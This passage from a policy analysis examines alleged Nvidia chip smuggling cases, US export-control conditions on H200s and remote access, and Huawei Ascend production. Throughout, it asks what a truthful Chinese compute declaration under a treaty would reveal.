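Prosecutors allege that the three also deceived inspectors by filling a warehouse with thousands of dummy servers after the real ones had left for China. Super Micro's compliance team counted 2,107 servers there in August 2025, according to EconoTimes. Prosecutors say that before a Commerce Department inspection that December, Sun and another broker used a hair dryer to move serial number stickers onto the dummies. A truthful Chinese register could expose such deception because it would include serial numbers that inspectors had seen in Southeast Asia.

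Sun has pleaded guilty to four counts, including conspiracies to violate export controls and to obstruct justice, according to The Indian Express' *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*. His plea agreement, which EconoTimes dates to 12 November 2026, requires him to give prosecutors information and testimony if they ask. The court is due to sentence him on 8 September 2027. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is due in court in May 2027. Chang, who prosecutors say lives in Taiwan, remains at large. Prosecutors have not charged Super Micro or Nvidia.

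On 1 October 2026 federal authorities arrested Greg Lui, the owner of a small California company, Earthmade Computer. Prosecutors accuse him of smuggling more than $300 million of servers to China through Malaysia and Singapore, as The Straits Times' *Man charged by US with illegally shipping Nvidia chips to China* reports. Their evidence includes an order for 27 servers with H100 chips, priced at about $7.6 million. The Los Angeles Times' *California man's smuggling scheme sent $300 million in AI hardware to China* adds that a packing list showed these servers going to Kuala Lumpur, and that an alleged accomplice soon afterwards emailed a Malaysian official saying all 27 had gone to China. Prosecutors also say that Earthmade received more than $176 million in 2024 from two shipping companies in Malaysia. These are allegations, and Lui faces more than 20 years in prison if convicted on all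 three counts.

Prosecutors in Keelung, a port city in Taiwan, charged nine people on 24 August 2026 over 130 servers containing Nvidia's B300, a newer Blackwell chip. They allege that 74 of the servers entered China. They described a senior Nvidia manager in Taiwan as the "central figure", according to China Economic Review's *Nvidia employees charged with smuggling chips to China* (2026). The article says the case is the first known indictment of an Nvidia employee over illegal exports.

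Prosecutors have also brought several smaller cases. In Singapore, they have linked about $390 million of transactions to a group accused of misrepresenting who would use the servers. One of the accused, Alan Wei Zhaolun of the Aperia Group, pleaded not guilty, as Hess (2026) reported in *Exec pleads no guilty in Singapore over alleged smuggling of Nvidia chips*. In California, federal authorities have charged the two owners of ALX Solutions. In Florida, prosecutors say that Janford Realtor, a firm that had never completed a property deal, acted as the buyer of chips meant for China. SFist's *East Bay Man at Center of Alleged Scheme to Smuggle Nvidia Supercomputers* (2025) reported four arrests in what appears to be the same case.

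The dollar values in these announcements can imply many more chips than reached China. In October 2025 Alan Hao Hsu and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty in Texas to smuggling. The U.S. Department of Justice's *U.S. Authorities Shut Down Major China-Linked AI Tech Smuggling Network* values the chips that Hsu and others exported or tried to export at $160 million or more. At the price in the Lui case, that would buy about 4,500 H100s. Epoch AI, working from the plea agreement, counts only 1,776 that reached China.

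Some smuggling attempts fail. The U.S. Department of Justice charged three people with using the names of Thai companies to order 750 servers, 600 of which contained controlled chips, for about $170 million in October 2023. The purchases had apparently fallen through by February 2024, and The Daily Signal reports that Nvidia and Super Micro tipped off federal investigators. Adding the $170 million to a total of smuggled goods would count chips that were never smuggled.

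### How much of the estimate the cases cover

Comparing these amounts with Epoch AI's median requires converting them to H100-equivalents. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion in the Super Micro case to about 80,000 chips, half of them B200s, for a total of about 141,000 H100-equivalents. If the $510 million of servers had the same mix of chips, they would equal about 29,000.

Prosecutors do not give the number of chips in the Lui case, but it can be estimated from the price of the order for 27 servers. If each server held the usual eight chips, the order contained 216 H100s at about $35,000 each, and $300 million would buy about 8,500. Some of Lui's chips were slower A100s, which would lower the total. But TecnoAndroid reports another order of 100 H100 servers for a little over €19 million, and at that price $300 million would buy about 11,000 chips.

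The Taiwanese case involves 130 servers with eight chips each, or 1,040 chips. If a B300 counts as 2.5 H100s, like the B200, these chips equal about 2,600 H100s, and those in the 74 servers that allegedly reached China equal about 1,500. The remaining figures in the table come from Epoch AI's list of cases. For the Singapore case, Epoch AI counts about 10,000 chips worth $250 million, less than the $390 million of transactions that prosecutors have linked to the group.

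| Case | Basis | High count (H100-equivalents) | Low count (H100-equivalents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro | $2.5 billion bought; $510 million allegedly shipped in spring 2025 | 141,000 | 29,000 |
| Lui | $300 million at $35,000 a chip | 8,500 | 8,500 |
| Taiwan | 130 servers; 74 allegedly in China | 2,600 | 1,500 |
| Singapore | Epoch AI's chip count | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Hao Global, ALX and Janford | Epoch AI's chip counts | 3,500 | 3,500 |
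| Total | | 165,600 | 52,500 |
| Share of the 660,000 median | | 25% | 8% |

On the high count, prosecutors have brought charges over about a quarter of the smuggled computing power. A full declaration would then reveal roughly 490,000 H100-equivalents that appear in no criminal case, or about 610,000 on the low count. Both figures are approximate, partly because Epoch AI's estimate stops at the end of 2025, while prosecutors allege Lui's scheme continued until August 2026.

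The 25 per cent is mostly an assumption, not a measurement of how much smuggling the authorities catch. Epoch AI reached its median partly by assuming that the known cases were about 25 per cent of the whole, so dividing the cases by the median mostly returns that figure. The high count would cover 57 per cent of the smuggled chips if smugglers brought in only 290,000 H100-equivalents, and 10 per cent if they brought in 1.6 million. An honest Chinese declaration would be the first good evidence of which total is closer to the truth, and US officials could use it to judge how well their controls had worked.

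### The claims about DeepSeek

Most of the criminal cases concern sellers, but the best-known allegation about smuggled chips concerns a user, DeepSeek. In December 2025 the technology news site The Information reported, citing unnamed people, that DeepSeek was developing its next model on smuggled Blackwell chips. According to the report, suppliers installed the servers in data centres outside China, where inspectors could see them, then took them apart and shipped the parts to China. Nvidia replied that it had seen no evidence of such "phantom" data centres and had received no tips about them. It called this kind of smuggling far-fetched but said it followed up any tip it received.

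In February 2026 Reuters reported a similar claim from a senior Trump administration official, who said that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells and probably kept them at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. The official did not explain publicly how the US government knew this. Nvidia declined to comment, and DeepSeek did not reply to Reuters. DeepSeek has said that it trained an earlier model, V3, on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia could once sell to China without a licence, but that statement does not cover any Blackwells it may have acquired later.

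The claims have since become somewhat easier to believe, because elaborate deception of inspectors is less far-fetched than Nvidia suggested. Prosecutors in the Super Micro case allege that smugglers sent the real servers to China and then showed inspectors fake ones, and one of the three defendants has pleaded guilty. This does not show that DeepSeek received any of the servers, and the published evidence against it still consists of anonymous statements.

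If DeepSeek's entry in a chip register included even one Blackwell at its own data centre, the chip type alone would confirm the central part of the allegation. If it listed only H800s, H20s and Huawei chips, US officials who believed the allegation would suspect that the declaration was false. DeepSeek might therefore be accused whichever list it submitted, unless inspectors could visit and confirm what it held.

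### What US agencies know already

A sceptic could argue that US agencies may already know about most of the smuggled chips, in which case China would lose little by declaring them. The agencies have customs data, intelligence reports, Nvidia's cooperation and now a broker who has promised to testify, and they surely know more than they publish. Epoch AI points out that BIS put a hold on Super Micro's shipments to the Southeast Asian buyer long before prosecutors made their allegations public.

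There are signs that the US government does not know the full extent of chip smuggling to China. In 2025 CNAS urged the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies to set up processes to determine the scale and locations of the smuggling and who was behind it. It attributed part of the uncertainty to BIS's small enforcement budget. At the December 2026 hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, said that senators still had to find out how the diversion had happened and who had known about it (Hendrix 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Intelligence agencies may know things that senators do not, but their knowledge probably also varies by type of information, and a declaration would add much more to some types than to others.

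Washington has several estimates of the smuggled stock, and the top of Epoch AI's plausible range is more than five times the bottom. A declaration that listed chip types would provide the first total backed by a government. A single national figure in H100-equivalents would not, because it would combine smuggled chips with lawful ones. It also would not expose any particular company.

A register would probably add most by showing who holds the chips. In the Super Micro case, the Justice Department's announcement refers only to customers in China. Prosecutors sometimes know more. The Los Angeles Times reports that Lui allegedly sold servers to the Chinese government, and TecnoAndroid reports that 92 of his servers ended up with a company in Hangzhou. C4ADS identified some universities as holders. But these cases cover a small part of the estimated stock of smuggled chips, and a seller who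 cooperates may know only the next dealer in the chain. A register would give the address of every declared smuggled chip, including chips whose sellers nobody has caught.

The objection is strongest for suppliers, because most of the people prosecutors have charged are sellers and brokers. The register would not name suppliers, but its serial numbers would help investigators find them, which matters most for the roughly three quarters of the median estimate that no case covers. Nvidia has difficulty tracing its chips to these suppliers on its own. According to The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026), Huang told senators that the diversion happened among "our customers' customers' customer" and said that the company had found no proof that Megaspeed had smuggled chips.

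None of the evidence so far amounts to an official admission. An indictment is an accusation, Sun's plea covers only his own conduct, and Huang spoke about smuggling in general without accepting that Nvidia had broken any rule. The university purchases come closest because they appear in Chinese government records, but they cover only 56 chips, and the contracts were not written for a foreign government to read. In a compute declaration, the Chinese government itself would tell Washington, for example, that a given company held 1,000 H100s at a given address. Beijing could then no longer dismiss the matter as an unproven American allegation, and the company could no longer deny having the chips.

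The objection therefore offers limited comfort to the company in the example. By Epoch AI's median estimate, the chance that its chips came through a scheme prosecutors have already charged is at most about one in four. Even if they did, prosecutors may know the reseller's name but not the company's.

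## Nvidia chips bought lawfully, stockpiled or rented abroad

A Chinese company with no smuggled chips could still hesitate to declare its stock honestly. US rules continue to apply after a lawful sale and can limit who uses a chip, for what purpose, and who buys it next, so a truthful declaration can reveal a breach that happened long after delivery. Even if nobody has broken a rule, the declared total would help Washington judge how well China could cope with the next restriction.

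### Older chips and the supercomputer rule

The oldest chips would be the safest to declare. High-Flyer, the hedge fund behind DeepSeek, has described a cluster of about 10,000 A100s. Chinese companies could buy this model without a chip licence until late August 2022, when the US government restricted it by a letter to Nvidia, before the general rule of October. Nvidia then sold the H800 in China for nearly seven months before the US government blocked it, according to the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank. An operator declaring A100s, A800s or H800s would mainly worry about invoices dated after the controls.

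H20s sold before April 2025 carry a further risk. Nvidia needed no licence to sell them for ordinary use, but a separate rule forbade exporting them to China if the exporter knew they would go into a "supercomputer", which BIS defines by total computing speed within a limited space. IFP calculated that a data centre with about 2,700 H20s would reach the threshold. That many H20s equal fewer than 400 H100s in speed, so even a fairly small data centre could count as a supercomputer.

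IFP used the limit to argue that the exports were probably illegal. By its figures, China had roughly 1 million H20s in early 2025, and ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million more for $16 billion. To stay under the limit, the three companies would have had to spread the new order over about 500 data centres, which IFP thought unlikely because AI developers gain so much from putting chips together. Its evidence about individual companies is weaker. Tencent's reports suggest that it trained its Hunyuan-Large model on H20s, but do not give the training time. IFP calculated that training would have taken at least four months on a cluster under the limit, and inferred that Tencent had probably used a larger one.

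A register could replace that inference with a declared count. If Tencent declared 6,000 H20s in one data hall, US officials would only have to show that the chips were close enough together and that the exporter had known of the plan.

A national total could also reveal unlicensed purchases. H20s shipped after 9 April 2025 needed a licence, and BIS knows how many it licensed. If China declared 1.8 million H20s and IFP's estimate of 1 million shipped before the requirement is about right, about 800,000 must have arrived later. Any of those that BIS had not licensed would be unlawful. Nvidia's sales records would give officials a more reliable figure for the earlier shipments than IFP's estimate.

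Evidence about lawful chips can lead to new restrictions, as it did with the H20. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have since ordered more than 3 million Nvidia RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, a less powerful model that complies with the export rules. The cards have a combined list price of over $35 billion, according to CNA's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval*. If a register showed the first deliveries in clusters of several thousand linked cards, the Commerce Department would have the sort of evidence that led it to restrict the H20, and it could act before Nvidia delivered the rest of the order.

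### The conditions on an H200

Buyers of the H200 have already had to disclose a lot to Washington. To qualify for case-by-case review under the January 2026 rule, the exporter must tell BIS how the Chinese recipient will guard the chips and how it screens its customers. If the recipient plans to rent the chips out, the exporter must also list the remote users in China, Macau, Russia and five other countries.

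Military users and organisations on the Entity List may not take part in the sale or use the chips remotely. The buyer cannot freely resell the chips, because transfers within China face a presumption of denial. The total computing power of the H200s that Nvidia ships to China and Macau may not exceed half that of the H200s it has shipped to US customers.

A compute declaration would let officials compare these undertakings with what happened. Suppose that BIS licensed 10,000 H200s for a Chinese cloud company, and that the company later declared them truthfully:

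| | Licence application | Declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Holder | The cloud company | The cloud company (8,000 chips) and a robotics firm (2,000) |
| Site | One data centre in eastern China | The same data centre and the robotics firm's building |
| Remote users | Twelve named companies | The same twelve and a university laboratory |

The serial numbers would show that the robotics firm's chips came from the licensed shipment. US rules define a transfer as a change of user or use. Here the user has changed, so somebody needed a licence, which BIS would probably have refused. If the cloud company had only moved the chips to another of its own buildings, it might have broken a security undertaking but would not have made a transfer. The laboratory's access would also be a breach if the laboratory was on the Entity List. MIRI's proposed register has no field for remote users, but a treaty that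 included checks on what the chips were doing could produce records that identified those users.

Some conditions cover AI models as well as chips. If the buyer rents out its H200s, neither it nor its customers may pass on the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of any model trained on them to a user not disclosed in the licence application, unless BIS agrees. Read literally, this would stop a customer from publishing a model it had trained on rented H200s. Yet Chinese companies now lead in models that anyone can download, as Lohn (2026) told a US congressional commission in *Chinese Acquisition of AI Technology*. A declaration that linked a popular Chinese model to a cluster of rented H200s would document the breach.

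Washington has few other ways to check. Tang and Tran (2026), in *A Changing Export Control Landscape*, note that buyers can redirect chips after import and that shell companies can hide the real user. They expect US officials to have difficulty auditing the conditions once the chips are in China. The rule lets BIS confirm an exporter's statements by any method it thinks appropriate, and does not exclude using a treaty register.

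Buyers also have a strong reason to break the ban on resale. CNA reports that by the end of October 2026, sellers in mainland China were asking more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) for a server with eight H200s, about three times the price a year earlier. At that price, a company with 10,000 licensed chips could sell them for over $1.1 billion.

### Deliveries and the stock in Hong Kong

So far few companies have had the chance to break these conditions. In April 2026 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told the Senate that China had not yet bought any of the newly permitted chips, according to Lohn. In July Jeffrey Kessler, who oversees export controls at the Commerce Department, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland and Hong Kong (Quaggin 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*).

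ByteDance and Tencent received their first Nvidia H200 chips in August. The US had licensed up to 100,000 for each company, but most had to stay outside the mainland, according to *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026). Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China* adds that the chips were to stay in Hong Kong, which lacks the electricity to run them.

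The figures published since then are hard to reconcile. CNA reports that in early November two people familiar with the matter said about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong. Another said several large internet companies had each obtained about 10,000. An H200 performs as many operations a second as an H100, so the chips in Hong Kong would have the computing power of about 600,000 H100s, nearly Epoch AI's median estimate for all the chips smuggled into China by the end of 2025.

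But Nvidia reported selling only $2.4 billion of licensed H200-generation chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). At $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips. If Kessler was right in July, nearly all of the 600,000 must have reached Hong Kong since then. Nvidia may not yet have recorded sales of chips that buyers cannot bring home, or the two people may have been wrong about the number.

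A Chinese declaration that covered Hong Kong would show how many chips are there and who owns them. US export controls treat Hong Kong as part of China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026), so US officials would expect Beijing to include those chips. The form would also have to state whether stored chips count, since a register of working clusters could omit them.

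The stock may not grow much further. On 17 November Nvidia told investors, without giving a reason, that it was no longer shipping licensed chips of this generation to China. The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026) cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, as saying that China had largely refused H200s even before that.

### What the stock reveals about the next restriction

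A restriction on new sales takes time to hurt a buyer who has chips in reserve. US officials could estimate the delay by dividing the number of unused chips by the monthly shortfall, which is the number of chips Chinese companies want to install each month minus the number they can still get elsewhere.

The number of chips Chinese companies can get elsewhere depends mostly on Chinese factories. Tang and Tran cite researchers who estimated that the new US policy would allow China to buy just under 1 million H200s, more than twice the number of comparable chips that Chinese factories were expected to make in 2026. The factories would therefore make fewer than 500,000, or about 40,000 a month. If Chinese companies wanted to install 70,000 a month, they would be short of 30,000, and the 600,000 chips in Hong Kong would cover the gap for 20 months. A stock of 90,000 would cover it for three months.

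The figure of 70,000 is invented, but the two results would lead to different policies. If China could last 20 months, a complete ban on Nvidia sales would achieve little before Chinese factories had time to expand. If it could last only three, the ban would soon force companies to postpone training runs, and Washington could use the threat of a ban in trade talks. A declaration would show US officials which result was closer to the truth. Repeated declarations would also show how fast companies were installing the chips, so officials would no longer have to guess the demand.

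US officials can already see some signs of shortage, such as the price of H200 servers. But they can't tell from prices how much of the shortage comes from US controls and how much from Beijing's own limits on imports. If Beijing released the chips in Hong Kong, prices could fall quickly without any change in US policy.

China might want the true figure known if its stock were large, since that would suggest that further restrictions were pointless. An honest count could help or harm China depending on the size of the stock, so Beijing would want to know that size before agreeing to declare it.

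### Chips that Chinese companies rent abroad

Chinese companies also use Nvidia chips that never enter China. *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of AI chips as US controls tightened, and attributes much of the growth in imports to data centres that sell computing power to Chinese customers.

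The scale is uncertain, but reactions to the November 2026 rule on remote access suggest that it is large. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, said that the rule "sets everyone back in China" (The Indian Express, *Nvidia stops shipping AI chips to China*). The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the new rules could reduce Nvidia's data centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year (The Vanguard USA). Nvidia expects no effect on its total revenue, because other buyers are waiting for its newest chips.

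Until November, a Chinese company that rented chips in Malaysia could reasonably have thought that everyone involved was obeying US law. In October 2023 BIS barred exports of advanced chips to other countries "for an entity" with its headquarters in China, but it did not say that this covered renting. National Law Review reports that BIS now reads the 2023 wording to include renting, which would mean that data centres renting such chips to Chinese companies have been breaking the rules for three years. Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past arrangements contestable.

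Operators could defend themselves by pointing to BIS's earlier actions. BIS advised that selling computing capacity fell outside its rules, and it supported a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, apparently because it thought it needed new powers, WilmerHale notes. The bill would extend export-control law to cloud computing. The House has passed it, though its committee on competition with China described it as merely clarifying existing law, according to Tang and Tran. The bill will lapse if the Senate does not pass it before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

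Suppose a Chinese company declares that it has rented 2,000 H100s in Malaysia since 2024. On BIS's reading, the entry records a violation by the supplier or the data centre, including where it took place and when it began. The data centre's operator must also obtain a licence, because 2,000 H100s exceed the new threshold of about 760. Operators that were already renting out this many have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence or face restrictions on future exports.

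Splitting the chips between sites would not necessarily keep them under the threshold. Two data centres with 500 H100s each would both be under it, but BIS adds them together if a network lets them share work. A register that listed interconnects could show whether they were linked.

Without BIS's claim about the past, some companies might have wanted to declare their rented chips. The Indian Express reports a study that found numerical patterns in the published weights of leading Chinese models suggesting that the developers had trained them on Blackwell chips. Such patterns might identify the type of chip but probably not where it was, so a developer that rented Blackwells in Malaysia would look the same as one that had smuggled them into China. The developer could clear itself of smuggling by declaring the rental, but that would expose the company that rented out the chips to a charge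 of breaking the 2023 rule.

Megaspeed, the Singaporean cloud company, is a larger case of the same ambiguity. According to press reports, it bought $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware between 2023, when it split from a Chinese gaming company, and late 2025. At $35,000 a chip, that would buy about 130,000 chips. Epoch AI counted between zero and 50,000 of Megaspeed's chips as smuggled, so on these figures at least 80,000 would have stayed outside China, where Chinese companies could have rented them. Megaspeed has denied breaking US export rules. The US government has reportedly wanted to put it on a restricted list (The Vanguard USA, *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad*, 2026). An honest register of the chips in its data centres, with serial numbers, could clear Megaspeed of smuggling if none were missing, but the company would still have to explain who had rented them.

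### Which state would declare rented chips

A treaty between the United States and China could leave out rented chips altogether. If each state declared the chips on its own territory, Malaysia would be responsible for reporting those in Malaysian data centres. If each state declared the chips its companies owned, Singapore would be responsible for reporting Megaspeed's. Neither Malaysia nor Singapore would be a party to the treaty. China would have to declare the rented chips only if the treaty counted chips by user. Beijing would then depend for the information on the Chinese tenants, who buy computing time and may not know the chips' serial numbers.

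The host countries may collect the information anyway. Malaysia's trade minister said in November that data centres there would have to disclose their AI chip imports and electricity use, The Vanguard USA reports. In the November rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the Commerce Department threatens countries that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and tighter licensing. The threat gives host governments a reason to look closely, but it could equally discourage them from publishing evidence that their data centres had broken the rules.

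The United States will soon learn more about these chips from its own licensing. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to the five countries named in the rule and to the United Arab Emirates, with exceptions for certain buyers, according to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026). Exporters must also check who owns a foreign data centre's customers. According to National Law Review, if the data centre withholds this information, the exporter must resolve the doubt before shipping. A Chinese list of rented chips would mainly help US officials find tenants that had hidden behind intermediaries. China's Ministry of Commerce has promised unspecified countermeasures against the new US rules, so Beijing is unlikely to volunteer such a list.

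### Whether Beijing can count the chips

Before declaring its chips, Beijing would have to find out what its own companies hold, and some have reason to hide foreign chips because officials want them to buy domestic ones. Officials have reportedly warned companies against foreign chips unless strictly necessary, and in some cases have approved imports only for buyers that also bought Chinese chips, in a ratio of 70 to 30, according to Tang and Tran.

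In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that customs officers were inspecting shipments at major ports for Nvidia chips. The next month Reuters reported that the government had ordered new data centres with state funding to use only Chinese AI chips. Projects less than 30 per cent complete had to remove any foreign chips they had installed or cancel plans to buy them.

Beijing has since loosened its limits on the H200 slightly. CNA cites a July report in The Information that officials had told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek they could get permission to buy limited numbers for training models. Approvals might total fewer than 200,000 chips, and officials wanted companies to use Chinese processors to run finished models.

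These approvals should give Beijing a good record of the H200s that entered the mainland officially. It could also check the warehouses in Hong Kong fairly easily. Its information on other Nvidia chips is probably much worse. Customs records would help with older lawful imports, but they would not show where an A100 went after its first owner sold it. Smuggled chips would appear there only under false descriptions, if at all. Public purchasing records would reveal a few more, such as the restricted chips that C4ADS found at universities. For the rest, officials would have to rely on company reports or inspect sites one by one.

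Companies that evaded US controls have often evaded Chinese ones too. Lohn told the commission that Chinese companies had smuggled billions of dollars' worth of chips despite restrictions on both sides. Even H200s, which Washington allows under licence, have reached China in small quantities through intermediaries and indirect routes, according to three people cited by CNA. Buyers who used these routes may have avoided Beijing's limits as well as the US conditions.

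The Chinese penalties could worry a company more than the American ones. A large internet company that obtained 15,000 H200s but had approval for only 10,000 would have to report the extra 5,000 to the government that decides its next import application. A data centre that kept its Nvidia chips after an order to remove them might lose its state funding. The company with 1,000 H100s would have to admit to Chinese officials that it bought them from a reseller who may never have declared them to customs.

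Such companies would report truthfully only if their own government promised not to fine them, seize the chips or refuse later applications because of what they declared. A US promise not to prosecute would not protect them from these penalties. Beijing may be reluctant to make such a promise, because it would be forgiving companies that ignored its campaign for domestic chips while their competitors obeyed and made do with fewer chips. Without the promise, Chinese officials could send Washington a figure that they believed but that was far too low.

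## Huawei's Ascend chips: yields and foreign parts

Beijing would find Huawei's AI chips much easier to count than Nvidia's. Huawei designs and sells the whole Ascend line, and its customers have no reason to hide the chips from Chinese officials, who want them to buy Chinese. But declaring the chips is risky because their number would show how well China's chip factories work, and that Huawei built many of the chips with foreign dies and memory. Users also face legal risk, because US guidance treats running an Ascend as a possible violation of export rules.

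### How an Ascend chip is made

Production starts at a foundry, a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The foundry prints many copies of a circuit on a round silicon wafer and cuts the wafer into dies. Some dies are defective, and the yield is the share that work. A packaging company then mounts one or more working dies on a base with very fine wiring, next to stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The dies do arithmetic on data from the memory. Packaging can also fail, which wastes the good dies and memory in the chip.

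The Ascend 910B has one die for arithmetic and four stacks of memory. The 910C, Huawei's main AI chip in 2025, has two of the same dies and eight stacks. Its successor, the Ascend 950, also has two dies, but Epoch AI estimates that each is about 400 square millimetres, compared with about 665 for the older ones. Epoch AI thinks Huawei shrank them because smaller dies are less likely to contain a defect.

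SMIC, China's most advanced foundry, and TSMC, the Taiwanese company that also makes Nvidia's chips, made the dies for the 910B and 910C. US rules forbade TSMC to make these dies.

### The dies from TSMC

The US government cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020. According to two unnamed sources cited by Reuters (via TechSpot), Huawei then gave its designs to Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, which passed them to TSMC. In autumn 2024 TechInsights, a Canadian research firm, took apart an Ascend 910B and found a TSMC die, Claims Journal (2025) reports. TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, and the US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025, according to Verdict.

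Government officials told CSIS that TSMC had made more than 2 million of these dies. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025), from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates more than 2.9 million. Both figures can be roughly checked against Epoch AI's estimate that the wafers were worth about $500 million. If TSMC charged about $10,000 a wafer, Huawei bought about 50,000 wafers. CSIS calculates that about 80 of the dies fit on each wafer, which gives a total of about 4 million. Two million working dies would mean a yield of 50 per cent, and 2.9 million would mean 73 per cent. Nvidia's yield was about 41.5 per cent in 2020, when it moved to the same generation of TSMC's technology, and foundries usually improve with practice. Both estimates are therefore plausible, though the price per wafer is only an assumption.

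The number matters to TSMC because the maximum fine depends on the value of the sales. In April 2025, The Japan Times carried a Reuters report that TSMC could face a penalty of $1 billion or more. US rules allow a fine of up to twice the value of the illegal transactions, and twice Epoch AI's $500 million is $1 billion. BIS rarely fines companies so heavily. Claims Journal notes that the disk-drive maker Seagate paid $300 million in 2023 after shipping more than $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei. A Taiwanese official has already acknowledged the affair to the *New York Times*, but a truthful Chinese count of the chips with TSMC dies could raise TSMC's maximum fine.

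The affair also changed the rules for other foundries. In early 2025 the Biden administration told them to presume that any chip made with 16- or 14-nanometre or finer technology was a controlled AI chip unless an exemption applied. (A smaller number means a newer process that packs circuits more densely.) The Trump administration said that May it would not enforce the rule, according to Tom's Hardware's *US lawmaker wants gov't to enforce regulation*, and in August 2026 the chairman of the House committee on competition with China asked the government to clarify that it still applied. BIS tightened the presumption in its November rule on remote access. Designers with a parent company in China can no longer overcome it unless BIS has authorised or approved them, according to The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026). TSMC has reportedly held back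 several shipments while it checks its customers.

Huawei may have used the same method for other parts. In September 2025 Patel and colleagues wrote that they believed TSMC was making Huawei's data centre processors, and the switches that link Ascend chips, for shell companies. They named no shell company. If they are right, the switches listed in a chip register would lead investigators to suppliers whom nobody has charged.

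### Telling TSMC's dies from SMIC's

For Huawei's newest chips, the model name is enough to identify the foundry that made the dies. Epoch AI says that SMIC makes the dies for the Ascend 950, so a declared 950 would point to a Chinese factory. A 910B or 910C could contain dies from SMIC or TSMC, so officials would also need to know when Huawei made the chip.

TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo in late 2024, but Huawei still had a stock of TSMC dies. Patel and colleagues expected that stock to run out by about June 2026. By that estimate, a 910C made in the second half of 2026 contains SMIC dies. An Ascend made in 2024 more likely contains TSMC dies, because SMIC was still struggling to start production. The proposed chip register has no field for the production date, but the draft treaty would also collect chip makers' sales records, and Huawei's could include the date for each serial number.

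Dates would not show who made the dies in chips from 2025, when Huawei was using dies from both foundries. Inspectors would need Huawei's batch records for that year, or would have to open a sample of chips, as TechInsights did.

Declaring that an Ascend die came from either TSMC or SMIC would point to a breach of US rules. A TSMC die is evidence of the sales through Sophgo. CSIS considers SMIC's 7-nanometre production illegal under US rules too, because it uses American equipment. The difference matters most for judging how good SMIC has become, since counting TSMC's dies as SMIC's would make its output look larger than it is.

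### How a count reveals yield

US officials could estimate SMIC's yield from four numbers. W is the number of wafers that SMIC uses for Ascend dies in a month, and G is the number of whole dies on each wafer. N is the number of finished chips that result, and D is the number of dies in each chip. SMIC starts W × G dies, and N × D of them end up in working chips, so:

yield = (N × D) / (W × G)

Suppose SMIC uses 5,000 wafers a month for the 910C. At 80 dies per wafer, that makes 400,000 dies a month. If successive declarations show that Huawei adds 60,000 chips a month, each containing two dies, then 120,000 of the 400,000 dies worked, a yield of 30 per cent.

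The declaration supplies only the number of chips. G and D follow from the chip's design, which anyone can measure by opening one, but officials have to estimate W. The answer changes a lot if their estimate of 5,000 wafers is wrong by half in either direction:

| Wafers SMIC really used | Dies started | Yield |
|---|---|---|
| 2,500 | 200,000 | 60% |
| 5,000 | 400,000 | 30% |
| 7,500 | 600,000 | 20% |

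An error of that size is quite possible. CSIS reported that SMIC was making about 20,000 wafers a month with its 7-nanometre technology and aimed for 50,000 a month by the end of 2025. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution researcher who testified to the House committee on competition with China, put Chinese foundries' total output at 20,000 advanced wafers a year. Chan probably meant 20,000 a month, because Huawei's phones alone would use that many in about two months.

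Phone shipments help estimate how many wafers are left for AI chips. Huawei says it has shipped more than 100 million devices with its own Kirin processors since August 2023, according to *Huawei's Kirin 9050 series has been mass-produced* (Global Times, 2026). A recent Kirin die measures 137 square millimetres, so about 450 fit on a wafer. CSIS puts the yield of these small dies at 50 to 70 per cent. At 60 per cent, 100 million devices would have taken about 370,000 wafers, or 10,000 a month over three years. Cambricon, another Chinese designer of AI chips, competes for the same production lines, according to Tom's Hardware. Even officials who knew SMIC's exact total output would have to guess how SMIC divided it among these chips.

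Even with the right number of wafers, four other things could mislead them:

- **Packaging losses.** Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 per cent of 910Cs survive packaging. To finish 60,000 chips, Huawei would have to assemble 80,000, which takes 160,000 good dies. SMIC's own yield in the example would then be 40 per cent, and the 30 per cent would be the combined result of both steps.
- **Delay.** JP Morgan estimates that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished chip, against about three months for similar chips at TSMC, according to Tom's Hardware. Officials have to compare the chips with the wafers of eight months earlier. If SMIC doubled its wafers in the meantime, using the current number would halve the apparent yield.
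- **TSMC's dies.** If 20,000 of the 60,000 chips contained dies from TSMC, SMIC supplied only 80,000 working dies, and the yield falls from 30 to 20 per cent.
- **Missing memory.** Huawei cannot finish a chip without memory, so good dies may sit in storage. The count then makes SMIC look worse than it is.

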